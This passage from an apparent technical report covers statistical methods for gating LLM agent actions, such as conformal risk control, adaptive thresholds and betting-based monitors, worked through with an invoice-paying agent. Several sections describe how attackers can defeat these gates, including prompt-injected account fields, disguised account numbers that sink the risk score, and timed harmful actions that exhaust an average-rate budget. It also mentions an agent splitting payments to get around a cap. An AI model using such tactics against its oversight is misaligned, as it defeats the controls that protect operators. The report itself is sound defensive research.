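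A later test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) was less favourable. It forecast how likely models were to begin a reply with an offensive word when users wrote toxic prompts, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such forecasts can fail when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. No forecast from common prompts can work if the model's behaviour on them reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind.

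Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that its worst failures follow the pattern. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the typical reduction was a factor of 3.3. The training uses the inputs they had, so it is unclear how well it would carry over to a kind of failure that those inputs did not include.

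*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the tail more efficiently and uses its estimates for test queries to calculate the chance that at least one very risky query will appear in later use. If 0.1% of queries are that risky, the chance of at least one among 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The test set was 309 queries in 25 wordings each, which is an easier test than an entirely new kind of request.

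Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate a small probability as a product of larger ones. Their program generates prompts at random, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates variations on them and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth three times, the responses that remain are of a severity with a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The program needed as few as 200 responses to make an estimate.

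Eshra and colleagues applied this to excessively long and repetitive responses, which a program can measure. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. The invoice company could use the method to compare two models on a failure it can already measure, but not to estimate how often its own agent will fail in a new way.

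## What remains of the guarantee when conditions change or someone attacks?

The guarantee from conformal risk control (CRC) no longer holds once future cases stop resembling the calibration set, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. Several methods recover part of the guarantee, but each needs something extra, such as knowledge of how conditions changed, an older version of the agent that was safe, or a verdict on every action. An operator with less than that can still control the long-run average of harm, but the harm could still come all at once.

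### How the past stops resembling the future

The invoice company used 499 past payments to choose its threshold. Ordinary changes can make those payments a poor guide to new ones. The company might open a branch abroad and have more foreign suppliers, or it might give the agent a second payment tool. The developer of the language model might release a new version that makes different mistakes.

The agent can also change its surroundings. If it pays every reminder promptly, suppliers may learn to send reminders earlier, making duplicates more common than in the calibration set. A thief who notices which emails lead to payments can write similar ones.

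Rahman and colleagues give a simple limit on how much damage a change can do to a fixed threshold. It uses the total variation distance between old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the threshold keeps expected harm within α under the old conditions, then under the new ones

expected harm ≤ α + total variation distance.

Suppose the share of payments to foreign suppliers rises from 5% to 20% and nothing else changes. The distance is 15 percentage points, so the limit rises from 2% to 17%. The actual rate would probably be lower. In the earlier example, 30% of foreign payments and 0.5% of domestic ones were wrong and got past the gate, so the overall rate would rise from just under 2% to 6.4%.

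The formula is often far too pessimistic. When Rahman and colleagues gradually added noise to their risk score, a fixed threshold for each role stayed within its 2% budget until the distance reached about 0.41. At that distance, the formula's upper limit is 43%. The formula is also hard to use, because an operator who doesn't know what has changed won't know the distance.

### Reweighting past cases to resemble present ones

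If the company does know what changed, it can count some past payments more heavily than others. Foreign payments are now four times as common as in the calibration set, so each past foreign payment gets a weight of 0.20/0.05, or 4. Each domestic one gets 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. The CRC rule then becomes

(w₁L₁(t) + … + wₙLₙ(t) + w) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w) ≤ α,

where wᵢ is the weight of past payment i and w is the weight of the next one, which the rule again treats as a total loss.

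The weights reduce the amount of evidence. A standard measure of what is left is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

With equal weights, the effective sample size is n. Here, with 25 foreign payments among the 499, it is about 340. If half of all payments were foreign, it would fall to about 95, because the result would depend mostly on those 25 cases.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, explain that this kind of reweighting requires the operator to know the ratio between the new and old frequencies, or to estimate it very accurately. It also requires cases that look the same to still have the same chance of each outcome. This can remain true when the share of foreign suppliers grows. It stops being true if a supplier starts billing in Canadian dollars without saying so, because its invoices look the same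 as before but paying them is now a mistake. Reweighting also can't account for a new payment tool, because no past payment used it.

ToolChain-CRC, Opoku and Banahene's method for whole runs, avoids having to know the ratio by using similarity instead. It summarises each run as a list of numbers that describe the request, the retrieved text, the tool calls and the answer. If d is the distance between past run i and the current run, then

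wᵢ = exp(−d/h) / (the sum of the same expression over all past runs).

The constant h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With h = 1, a run at distance 2 counts 14% as much as one at distance 0.

These weights give a weaker guarantee than the original. Opoku and Banahene prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most α + L × W, where W is the remaining distance between the current runs and the reweighted past ones, and L is how fast risk can change with distance. The method also has to leave a safety margin of √(ln(m/δ)/(2n_eff)) below α, where m is the number of thresholds it considers and n_eff is the effective sample size. With 100 thresholds, δ at 10% and an effective sample size of 340, this margin is 10 percentage points, so a gate with their target of α = 8% could never accept a run.

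In one test, Opoku and Banahene estimated L from past data and added L × W to the safety margin. After conditions changed, the median total was 67.5 percentage points, more than eight times the 8% target. The measured rate of accepted failures was only 0.3%, so the method worked in that test, but the theorem's guarantee was too loose to ensure that it would.

In a test that added one component at a time, most of the protection came from calibrating on whole runs instead of final answers, which reduced accepted failures from 11.1% of runs to 0.4%. Adding similarity weights lowered this to 0.3%, and correcting for effective sample size lowered it to 0.2%. Over the same steps, the share of runs that the system refused or interrupted rose from 77% to 90%. Weighting contributed much more in the harder test with a search and counting tool, where only the full method met the target.

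Opoku and Banahene acknowledge these limits. They advise operators to abstain more often and collect new runs when the effective sample size is small or the distance is large.

### Limiting how far a new agent departs from an old one

When the change comes from the agent itself, the operator can know the ratio exactly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this observation. It describes an agent by its policy, the probability that it chooses each action in a given situation. A developer can calculate how likely a new model is to take each action, even though nobody knows how the world will respond.

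The method needs an old policy whose harm is already within the budget, and combines it with a new policy that performs better but may not be safe. In each situation, the combined policy chooses an action with a probability proportional to

min( new probability, β × old probability ).

Given an ambiguous invoice, the old agent would pay 10% of the time and the new one 80%, and each would otherwise ask the supplier. If β is 2, the terms for paying and asking are min(0.8, 0.2) and min(0.2, 1.8), both 0.2, so the combined agent pays half the time. If β is 1, it pays a third of the time. It behaves like the new agent when β is 8 or more, and like the old one when β is close to zero.

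The weighted rule above then sets β. Each past case gets a weight equal to the combined policy's probability of the action taken, divided by the old policy's. At β = 2, a case where the old agent paid such an invoice counts five times (0.5/0.1), because the combined agent would pay it five times as often. The search starts with the smallest β and stops at the first value that exceeds the budget.

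Harm can rise or fall as β grows, so the one-way argument behind CRC doesn't apply. Prinster and colleagues prove instead that, for losses between 0 and 1, expected harm is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε.

Here ε is the proportion by which β would change if someone swapped one calibration case for another. If β typically changed by 5%, a 2% limit would become 6.9%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute when the agent has had several earlier policies, so the experiments use approximations.

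In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulation of protein design, where some sequences are impossible to make. The share of impossible proposals soon rose above 80% without the method, but followed the limit the researchers chose when they used it. Moderate limits, above 60%, also led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

An invoice agent would be harder to control this way. The method needs the probability of each action, which many companies that rent a model can't get. An LLM agent can also reach the same payment through countless chains of reasoning, and its probability of paying is the sum over all of them. Finally, the guarantee holds only if the agent keeps receiving the same kind of invoices. It covers a new model reading those invoices, but not an attacker who sends a different kind.

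### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that when changes can be large, sudden and unknown, methods that tolerate limited departures from exchangeability no longer help. Online methods still offer a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over the whole stream of cases.

Gibbs and Candès introduced one such method, adaptive conformal inference. It makes prediction sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same idea directly to decisions. For the payment gate, the update is

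tₖ₊₁ = tₖ + η × (α − ℓₖ),

where tₖ is the threshold for payment k and η is the step size. The loss ℓₖ is 1 if the gate let through a wrong payment, and 0 if the payment was right or the gate held it back.

With a budget of 1% and a step size of 0.05, each wrong payment lowers the threshold by 0.0495, and every other outcome raises it by 0.0005. It therefore takes 99 harmless payments to bring the threshold back up after one wrong payment.

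The proof needs no probability at all. Adding up the updates over n payments gives

average loss = α + (t₁ − tₙ₊₁) / (η × n).

The average can therefore exceed α by much only if the threshold has fallen a long way. But risk scores are never negative, so once the threshold is below zero, the gate refuses everything. The loss is then zero and the threshold rises again. It can never fall below −η, so

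average loss ≤ α + (t₁ + η) / (η × n).

The extra term shrinks towards zero as n grows. This holds for any sequence of payments, including one that an adversary designs.

The guarantee requires that a cautious setting be safe. Lekeufack and colleagues assume only "eventual" safety, where harm falls to an acceptable level within some fixed number of steps after the system becomes cautious. For example, a robot that is already moving may take a moment to stop. An agent that has already scheduled a year of payments would need a much longer delay, and each step of delay adds 1/n to the bound.

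Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on stock prices, predicting a range for each price movement that should be right 90% of the time. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version with fixed settings failed badly on the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90%. The adaptive version did well on all 12 stocks they examined.

### Ten deletions in a thousand actions

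A 1% limit on the average rate of harmful actions allows ten in 1,000, regardless of when they happen. An agent could delete ten databases in its first ten actions, do no harm in the next 990, and meet the limit exactly.

The formula allows even more than that at the start. If the gate begins with a threshold of 0.46 and a step size of 0.05, the extra term after 1,000 actions is 1.02 percentage points, so the limit is 2.02%, or 20 deletions. An adversary can reach this limit by starting with ten deletions in a row, each with a risk score near zero, which lower the threshold from 0.46 to just below zero. The gate then blocks the next 70 actions, reopens slightly, and lets through about one more deletion every hundred actions, for a total of 20.

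A larger step size would close the gate sooner, but would also make it react strongly to single mistakes. The gate also opens during quiet periods. After 1,000 payments without a harmful one, the threshold would rise from 0.46 to 0.96, so an attacker who waited that long would find the gate almost fully open.

A robot can meet a safety target on average and still have an accident, as happened in Lekeufack and colleagues' own experiment. They simulated a robot crossing a crowded square, and the method was supposed to keep its average distance from the nearest person above two metres. With a small step size, the average was 3.3 metres, but the robot still hit someone. With larger step sizes, it crossed safely in about 17 seconds. The experiment used one scene with one starting point, so it provides little evidence about how to choose a step size elsewhere.

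Long-run averages suit losses that a company can absorb and spread over time, such as $50 overpayments. When the company can't absorb the loss, as with a deleted database, it needs to know about the first one.

The method also has to learn how each approved payment turned out before it can adjust its threshold. Unlike some alternatives, it doesn't need this information for refused payments, because their loss is zero by definition. But if suppliers take 90 days to complain, the threshold for today's payment reflects conditions from three months ago.

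### A limit that holds at every moment

A stronger guarantee, called anytime-valid, gives a stated probability that the risk stays within budget throughout deployment. This matters even when conditions stay the same. Suppose the company recalibrates every week as its clerks check more payments, and each new threshold has a 90% chance of meeting the budget. Over a few years, some thresholds will almost certainly fail. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) prove that with the usual safety margins, the threshold exceeds the budget infinitely often if data collection continues forever.

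Hultberg and colleagues derive a margin large enough to cover all sample sizes at once. With 499 checked payments and a 2% budget, plain CRC allowed nine wrong payments at or below the threshold, and the version with 90% confidence allowed five. Their formula allows two, if the company decides in advance to start at 499 payments. That puts the threshold at 0.12, so the gate would let through 286 of the past payments instead of 446.

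This protects a company that keeps recalibrating, but not if its conditions change. Hultberg and colleagues assume that the data are independent draws from one source. They extend the result to a changed source only if the operator knows the exact weights.

### Betting against an unsafe threshold

Khosravi and Huo's method, Conformal Selective Acting, avoids assuming exchangeability by collecting its evidence from the live stream. It uses the same kind of betting as the calibration method that certified the most configurations in Kotte's experiments, but the betting continues while the system is in use.

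Each candidate threshold has its own gambler, who starts with $1. Whenever an output scores at or below the threshold, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 − b × (loss − α),

where b is the size of the bet. With a 2% budget and b at 0.5, a harmless output multiplies the wealth by 1.01 and a harmful one multiplies it by 0.51. If exactly 2% of outputs are harmful, the average factor is 0.98 × 1.01 + 0.02 × 0.51 = 1, so the game is fair. If more are harmful, the gambler loses on average.

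Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 1/W chance of ever reaching $W. To see why, suppose many gamblers play, and each stops on reaching $10. Their average wealth can't exceed the $1 they started with, but it would if more than 10% of them reached $10.

The argument holds as long as the game is unfavourable at each step, given everything that has happened so far, even if the outputs are dependent or someone retrains the model between them. So the method certifies a threshold if the wealth ever gets high enough, and it always uses the highest certified threshold.

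Small budgets make this slow. With 15 candidate thresholds and δ at 10%, the wealth has to reach $300, because the method divides its allowance for error among the thresholds and keeps half in reserve. Reaching $300 takes about 95 harmless outputs in a row with a 20% budget, but about 13,700 with a 2% budget, which is about 685 working days at 20 payments a day. It takes this long partly because the method bets cautiously. If it always placed the largest bet allowed, about 560 harmless outputs would be enough for the 2% budget, but one harmful output would then halve the wealth.

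### What Conformal Selective Acting assumes

Under its assumptions, the method keeps the rate of harm among released outputs below

α + an allowance for drift + a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N,

where N is the number of outputs released so far. This holds at every moment together, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The margin was worth 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points in Khosravi and Huo's experiments, which would be a lot on top of a 2% budget.

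The most important assumption is about drift. The basic version never withdraws a certificate. If a threshold is safe for a month, the gambler's wealth grows, and that wealth still counts if the threshold later becomes unsafe. The proof therefore assumes that the highest safe threshold never falls. A second version cancels all certificates at fixed times and starts again, which takes 100 to 400 outputs each time by Khosravi and Huo's estimate. It assumes that the highest safe threshold falls by at most one step on the grid of thresholds between restarts. An attack that suddenly makes low-scoring payments dangerous would violate both assumptions.

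The method also assumes that a higher risk score means higher risk, and that nobody changes the score or the model between an output and its verdict.

Finally, it needs a verdict on every output, including those it refuses. Without verdicts on refused outputs, the gate stays valid but can't loosen, because there is no data to show that a higher threshold would be safe. The invoice company's clerks would have to check every payment, which would defeat the gate's purpose. They could check a random tenth instead, but certification could then take up to ten times as long.

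In Khosravi and Huo's setting, a program judges each output in a fraction of a millisecond. If the program is also reliable, the operator could run it before the agent acts and block whatever fails. The method makes most sense when every output gets a reliable verdict, but too late to stop the action.

### Experiments with Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on questions from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. They counted a stream as a violation if its harm rate ever exceeded the budget.

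| Test | Streams | Violations | Outputs released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sets of questions | 480 | 0 | 29% to 72% at the main budgets |
| Five models retrained during use | 100 | 0 | At least 50% at the main budgets |
| Sixteen hostile orderings of the questions | 160 | 0 | None at all in 9 of the 16 |

Khosravi and Huo's method has an impressive record on violations. In the hostile orderings, adaptive conformal inference violated the budget in 15 of the 16 cases, and plain CRC did so in four. However, Khosravi and Huo say in their summary that their method never refuses everything, which the last row of the table contradicts. Plain CRC also released nothing in nine of the 16 cases.

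The first two tests are weaker evidence about changing conditions. The researchers extended the streams in the second test by replaying the recorded outputs in shuffled order, which probably removed much of the drift that retraining had caused. The main budgets were also generous, from 5% to 25% in the first test and from 15% to 40% in the second. None of the systems was an agent that uses tools.

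### Sixteen changes of dataset

Kotte tested what happens when an operator moves a system to new material without recalibrating it. In one test, for example, a model calibrated to mark names in one collection of texts was then used on another. The error budget was 10%, but across 16 such transfers, the average share of an output that was wrong ranged from 40% to 84%.

Fixed thresholds broke the limit on 14 of the 16 transfers, and so did adaptive conformal inference at each of seven step sizes. The few runs that met the limit refused nearly everything.

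Part of the explanation is that Kotte counted errors among released outputs, while the adaptive update controls errors among all proposals. If 84% of outputs are wrong, a gate can release 12 of every 100, ten of them wrong, and still meet its 10% limit, because the limit counts errors as a share of all 100. But adaptive inference also exceeded this easier limit on 11 of the 16 transfers at the main step size.

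The threshold update in Kotte's paper may be a further problem. The system releases an output when its reliability score is above the threshold, but the printed update raises the threshold after good results and lowers it after bad ones, which would make the gate stricter when things go well and looser when they go badly. If the code does the same, these failures are weaker evidence about adaptive inference itself.

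Adaptive inference did much better than fixed thresholds when conditions changed gradually. In a test that split the data by date or source, fixed thresholds broke the limit in 15 of 25 configurations and adaptive ones in one. When Kotte made difficult cases up to three times as common, violations rose from 8% to 56% with fixed thresholds but stayed below 12% with adaptive ones.

Kotte then tried a monitor that works like Conformal Selective Acting and gets a verdict on every output, released or not. It certified none of the 16 transfers, so it never broke the limit. On easier material it released between 65% and 97% of outputs, so it does not always refuse. By Kotte's formula for the minimum refusal rate, even a monitor with perfect knowledge would have had to refuse between 33% and 82% of outputs on the transfers.

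Kotte also proves that verdicts on refused outputs are essential. If a system learns the outcomes of only the outputs it releases, and conditions can change in any way, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee the limit at every moment. The system would have to release outputs to find out whether releasing them is safe. A monitor that also receives verdicts on refused outputs can withhold everything until it has good enough evidence to start releasing.

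Full feedback still comes only after the action. If an attacker keeps everything harmless until the gate opens, the monitor detects the first harmful payment only after the money is gone.

### How harmless traffic hides attacks

Attackers choose their inputs, so they can concentrate on whatever the gate misses. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed. An attacker who learns which wording worked can then use it every time.

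A guarantee can also hold while the gate stops no attacks at all. Let π be the share of account fields that someone attacks, and let V_att be the share of those attacks that succeed. Rahman and colleagues point out that a field nobody attacked can't contain an attacker's value, so the overall rate of violations is

V = π × V_att.

If 0.1% of fields are attacked, V can't exceed 0.1%, even if every attack succeeds. Suppose the company's agent fills in 100,000 account fields and thieves attack 100 of them. If all 100 payments go to the thieves, V is still only a tenth of the company's 1% budget. If word spreads and thieves attack 5% of fields and still succeed every time, V rises to 5% even though the gate hasn't changed.

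To avoid this, the company can calibrate on attacked fields only. The guarantee then limits V_att however common attacks are. But the CRC rule needs at least 99 attacked examples to support a 1% limit, and most companies have too few real ones. They would have to create attacks themselves, and the guarantee would apply only to attacks of the same kind.

Rahman and colleagues' own results don't depend on harmless traffic, because 85% to 94% of the target fields in their tests (those that specify who receives something) were attacked. V and V_att were therefore almost equal. At most 0.4% of attacked targets got through with a separate threshold for each role, compared with up to 5.5% with one threshold for all fields and a 10% budget.

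### Separate limits for each role under attack

Rahman and colleagues also kept their thresholds fixed and changed the conditions. The table compares CRC for each role with their imitation of PACT, which uses a fixed threshold. The budget for targets was 2%.

| Change since calibration | CRC for each role | Imitation of PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Eight new combinations of attack and model | Within budget in all of them | Within budget in 61% on average |
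| 24 combinations of model and unfamiliar tools | Within budget in all 24 | Within budget in 14 |
| Attacker picks the least detectable of several successful attacks | 0.0% of targets violated | 3.6% to 6.5% of targets violated |

These results are observations, not guarantees, and Rahman and colleagues use the word "certificate" only when calibration and test cases are exchangeable or after a new calibration. If a test with 725 fields finds no violations, and the fields are independent, the true violation rate under those conditions is probably below 0.4%. That limit doesn't apply to new attacks.

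Conformal calibration also accounts for only part of the benefit. In the eight new combinations of attack and model, fixed thresholds for each role did just as well without it, so the benefit there came from treating the roles separately. Calibration helped more with unfamiliar tools, where the uncalibrated version stayed within budget in only 19 of the 24 cases. When the researchers set new thresholds from a sample of the changed data, the calibrated version met the budget 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the uncalibrated version.

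CRC for each role also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields, compared with only 6.6% for the imitation of PACT. The attacks tested were weaker than some real ones would be. The researchers excluded attacks that use a model's internal calculations to optimise the wording, and they replayed recorded runs, so attackers could not respond to the gate's decisions.

Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker defeats the score itself. The score checks for text that the agent has copied from an untrusted source, so they removed the attacker's exact text from the score's input, as if the attacker had conveyed an account number without writing it out. The score's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than random. With the old threshold, the imitation of PACT let through violations in 4.8% of targets on average and 60% in the worst case.

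After recalibration on the new attacks, CRC for each role brought the rate down to 0.04%, but this meant blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields. A score that also recognised fragments of disguised text reduced that share to 64%. The recalibration required labelled examples of the new attack, which a company can get only by inventing the attack first or by falling victim to it.

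## How can fixed rules and statistical limits work together?

Fixed rules should block every harm that a company can describe and check for, and would never accept. A calibrated gate then limits how often other harm gets through, and delays and backups help the company undo what passes both. The company can always add the failure rates of these layers, but it can multiply them only if the layers fail independently. It also has to calibrate the gate with the rules already running and plan for the actions the gate refuses.

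### A layered design for the invoice agent

Fixed rules should handle payments above $5,000, because the company never wants the agent to make one and software can check the amount. The company also never wants the agent to pay money the company doesn't owe, but no software can reliably check for that, so the gate should handle it.

Paying the same sum to the same account twice in a month falls in between. Software can detect it, but the second payment is sometimes legitimate. A rule can handle such cases if it can ask a person instead of only allowing or denying the call. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, answers each call with allow, deny or prompt. It applies its strictest safety checks before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override those checks. If the invoice company sets its repeated-payment rule to prompt, a clerk sees Thursday's duplicate payment for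 the furniture before it goes out, and payment for a genuine second order is delayed rather than blocked.

| Layer | At the invoice company | What the company can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the gate's software can log in to the bank | No payment goes around the gate |
| Rules that deny | Schema, $5,000 per payment, 20 payments a day | No payment breaks these rules |
| Rules that ask | Repeated sums, new or changed accounts | A clerk sees every such payment |
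| Calibrated gate | Holds payments with a high risk score | On average, at most 2% of the payments that reach the gate are wrong and get past it |
| Delay and records | Payments leave the next working day, and clerks compare them with suppliers' statements | Clerks have a day to cancel, and a chance to find errors later |

The rules come first partly because they take little compute to apply. In *NOMOS* (2026), an LLM turns a written policy into rules once, and software then applies them to each call in about 3 microseconds. Using an LLM to check every consequential action instead took 347 LLM calls over 250 simulations, and task success didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

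The last layer works best together with the caps, which allow at most $100,000 to leave in a day. If clerks look for wrong payments only once a month, up to $2.1 million could be paid out wrongly over 21 working days before anyone notices. A reliable daily check would reduce that to $100,000. This limit doesn't depend on the risk score or on the agent's error rate.

### How guarantees combine

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract for each of three layers. If a layer's assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability, and that guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In the paper's example, a care robot, one layer checks that the robot's plan follows the caregiver's wishes and the rules, the next checks that the robot may act in its surroundings, and the last controls its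 movements.

CRC assumes that losses have an upper limit, and the invoice agent's fixed cap on payments guarantees one. If a single mistake could cost millions, the company's 499 past cases would be far too few to support a useful limit on the expected loss.

Bensalem and colleagues work through an example with made-up but plausible numbers, in which the robot's three layers hold 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. There are three ways to combine them:

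- The failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%. All three layers therefore hold at least 77% of the time, however their failures coincide.
- If the layers fail independently, all three hold 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 78.7% of the time.
- The chain rule of probability uses each layer's success rate on the cases where the earlier layers held. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, these rates might be 94% and 96%, which gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 85.7%.

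The chain rule is exact, but it requires measuring those conditional rates, which is difficult when the steps of a run affect each other and one LLM serves several layers. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". The simple sum can be used now, and it shows how much a weak layer matters. If the second layer held only 75% of the time, the 77% would fall to 62%, and improving both other layers to 99% would raise it only to 73%.

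Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, use the same kind of sum for agents that read screenshots and documents. Their gate ignores what the model says about a page. Separate checkers have to confirm each fact that the action depends on, such as the amount printed on an invoice. A false claim by the model can then unlock an action only if the list of facts leaves out one that matters, the action bypasses the gate, or a checker confirms something false. So

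P(a false claim unlocks the action) ≤ P(missing fact) + P(bypass) + the sum of the checkers' false approval rates.

The invoice company can do a similar calculation. Up to 2% of proposed payments are wrong and pass the gate. Suppose a software fault lets another 0.1% bypass it. In the calibration set, 1.2% of payments were wrong but held back, and if clerks approve a third of those, they add 0.4%. The total is at most 2.5%, so to stay within 2% overall, the company has to set the gate's limit below 2%.

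### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

Adding failure rates is right when any one failure is enough to cause harm. When two checks look for the same mistake, harm requires both to miss it. Their miss rates can't simply be multiplied, because both checks may miss the same cases, as they did in Li's security agent.

Suppose the gate misses 10% of wrong payments, and a second model that reviews what the gate lets through also misses 10% of wrong payments. Without data on how often both miss the same payment, the company can claim only that at most 10% of wrong payments get past both, not 1%.

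Multiplying error rates can badly underestimate how many errors get through, as an experiment reviewed by Samani and Atkeson shows. GPT-4 judged 100 of its own plans for rearranging blocks. 45 of the plans were invalid, and 39 of the 100 verdicts were wrong. Multiplying the two rates predicts about 18 approvals of invalid plans, but GPT-4 approved 38. GPT-4 is an old model, but any model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

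Zhang and colleagues also multiply error rates when several checkers examine the same fact. They warn that the result is too optimistic if an attacker controls both a page's code and its appearance. Their formula requires only that each pair of checkers be independent. That justifies multiplying the error rates of two checkers but not three, because three checkers can all fail together more often than the product of their error rates, even when every pair is independent.

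The company can avoid assuming independence by testing the second check on wrong payments that the first check missed. If the second check misses 60% of those, the combined miss rate is 10% × 60%, or 6%. This test needs many labelled mistakes, because it can use only the ones that the first check missed.

### Calibrating the gate with the rules in place

The company also has to calibrate the gate on the kind of cases it will receive, which are the ones that pass the rules. Suppose the company has 999 past proposals, 400 of which were malformed calls that the schema check rejects. Those calls could never have moved money, so they count as harmless. With a 2% budget, the CRC rule allows 19 wrong payments, because (19 + 1)/1,000 is 2%. But all 19 are among the 599 proposals that reach the gate, where they make up 3.2%. Calibrating on those 599 alone would allow only 11 wrong payments.

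The company should collect its calibration cases with the rules switched on, while clerks approve every payment. Deleting the rejected proposals from an old log isn't enough, because blocking can change what the agent proposes next. *What Can Be Enforced?* shows that when this happens, records of the agent running without a gate may not reveal how it behaves with one. For example, the agent may respond to the cap by splitting a large payment in two, and those two payments wouldn't appear in a log from before the cap.

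The gate's refusals can also change the agent's behaviour, so the agent should stop work on an invoice at the first refusal and let a clerk finish it.

A change to the rules requires a new calibration. If the company raises its cap to $20,000, the gate will receive large payments that the old calibration set didn't contain, and the largest possible loss will be four times as high. Even a stricter rule can make the old calibration invalid, because the agent may look for a way around it. Switching to a new language model also requires a new calibration. Bensalem and colleagues note that the contracts can stay the same, but someone has to estimate all their probabilities again.

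The company also needs to notice changes that nobody announced. Samani and Atkeson point out that outcomes are known only for the contributions a system uses or checks, and they recommend checking a random sample. If clerks check one in 20 payments that pass the gate, each checked payment should count 20 times in the estimate of the error rate. Held payments count once because clerks check all of them.

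### Who handles the refused actions?

An agent that proposes 10,000 actions a day and abstains on 10% of them creates 1,000 reviews a day. At three minutes each, these take 50 hours, more than six people can do in a working day. If the staff can carefully check only 300 a day, the queue grows by 700 a day. A looser threshold would shorten the queue but exceed the risk budget, so the operator has to slow the agent down, improve its risk score or find another reviewer.

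Most of these reviews find nothing wrong, which makes it hard for reviewers to stay attentive. In the invoice example, 47 of the 53 payments that the gate held back were correct. The company can probably cope, because it makes only 20 payments a day and the gate holds back about two of them.

A more cautious model could take over some of the reviews. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses CRC to set the threshold at which a primary model passes a case to a "Guardian", which can be a more cautious model or a human expert. The threshold keeps the rate of undesirable outcomes within a chosen limit. At the same cost, this method was more accurate than randomly dividing cases between the models.

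For a handover based on a risk score S and a threshold t, the loss in each case is

L(t) = the primary model's loss if S ≤ t, and the Guardian's loss otherwise.

Raising the threshold gives more cases to the primary model. The usual CRC proof requires that the loss never fall as this happens, so the Guardian must do at least as well as the primary model in every case, not just on average. A cautious Guardian that sometimes rejects the right answer and picks a wrong one doesn't meet this condition. The operator could then use a method such as Learn then Test, which doesn't require it. With either method, if the Guardian is wrong 3% of the time, giving it every case can't bring the total error rate below 2%.

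### Letting the agent quit

An agent can also decide for itself to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that combined vague instructions with risky tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. Another LLM scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Telling the models they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table shows how much the effect of the stronger instruction varied.

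| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

The small average loss of helpfulness is a little misleading because the six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average, while the others, most of which rarely quit, gained slightly. All the tasks were also chosen to be risky, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models would needlessly abandon ordinary work.

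Still, a paragraph of instructions is worth adding because it takes almost no effort. It guarantees nothing, since the model may ignore it, as Llama mostly did. The company should add it before calibrating the gate, because an agent that quits doubtful cases will send the gate a different mix of payments.

### When stopping is not safe

All these methods assume that refusing an action does no harm. That is nearly true for paying an invoice, where the worst result is usually a late fee. But if an agent cancels a user's flight and then stops before booking another, the user is left without a seat.

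Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a guardrail needs a way to recover from danger as well as detect it. They borrow the safety filter from control engineering. A monitor estimates whether the agent could still avoid failure after the proposed action. If not, a recovery policy chooses a safer action. They train both together in a simulator so that the monitor triggers the recovery policy early enough for it to work.

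In one test, an agent had a shopping cart worth $469.89, a budget of $50 and five chances to remove an item before checkout. A Llama agent removed five items but left two worth $118.98, because it had used its chances on cheaper ones. A guard that checked each removal separately would have had no reason to block any of them, since each one lowered the total. The trained guardrail, ReGuard, finished with a total of $40.94.

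ReGuard kept to the budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the small model it was built on. GPT-4o also kept to the budget for seven, without any special training. In simulated driving, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, reached the goal safely in 39.5%.

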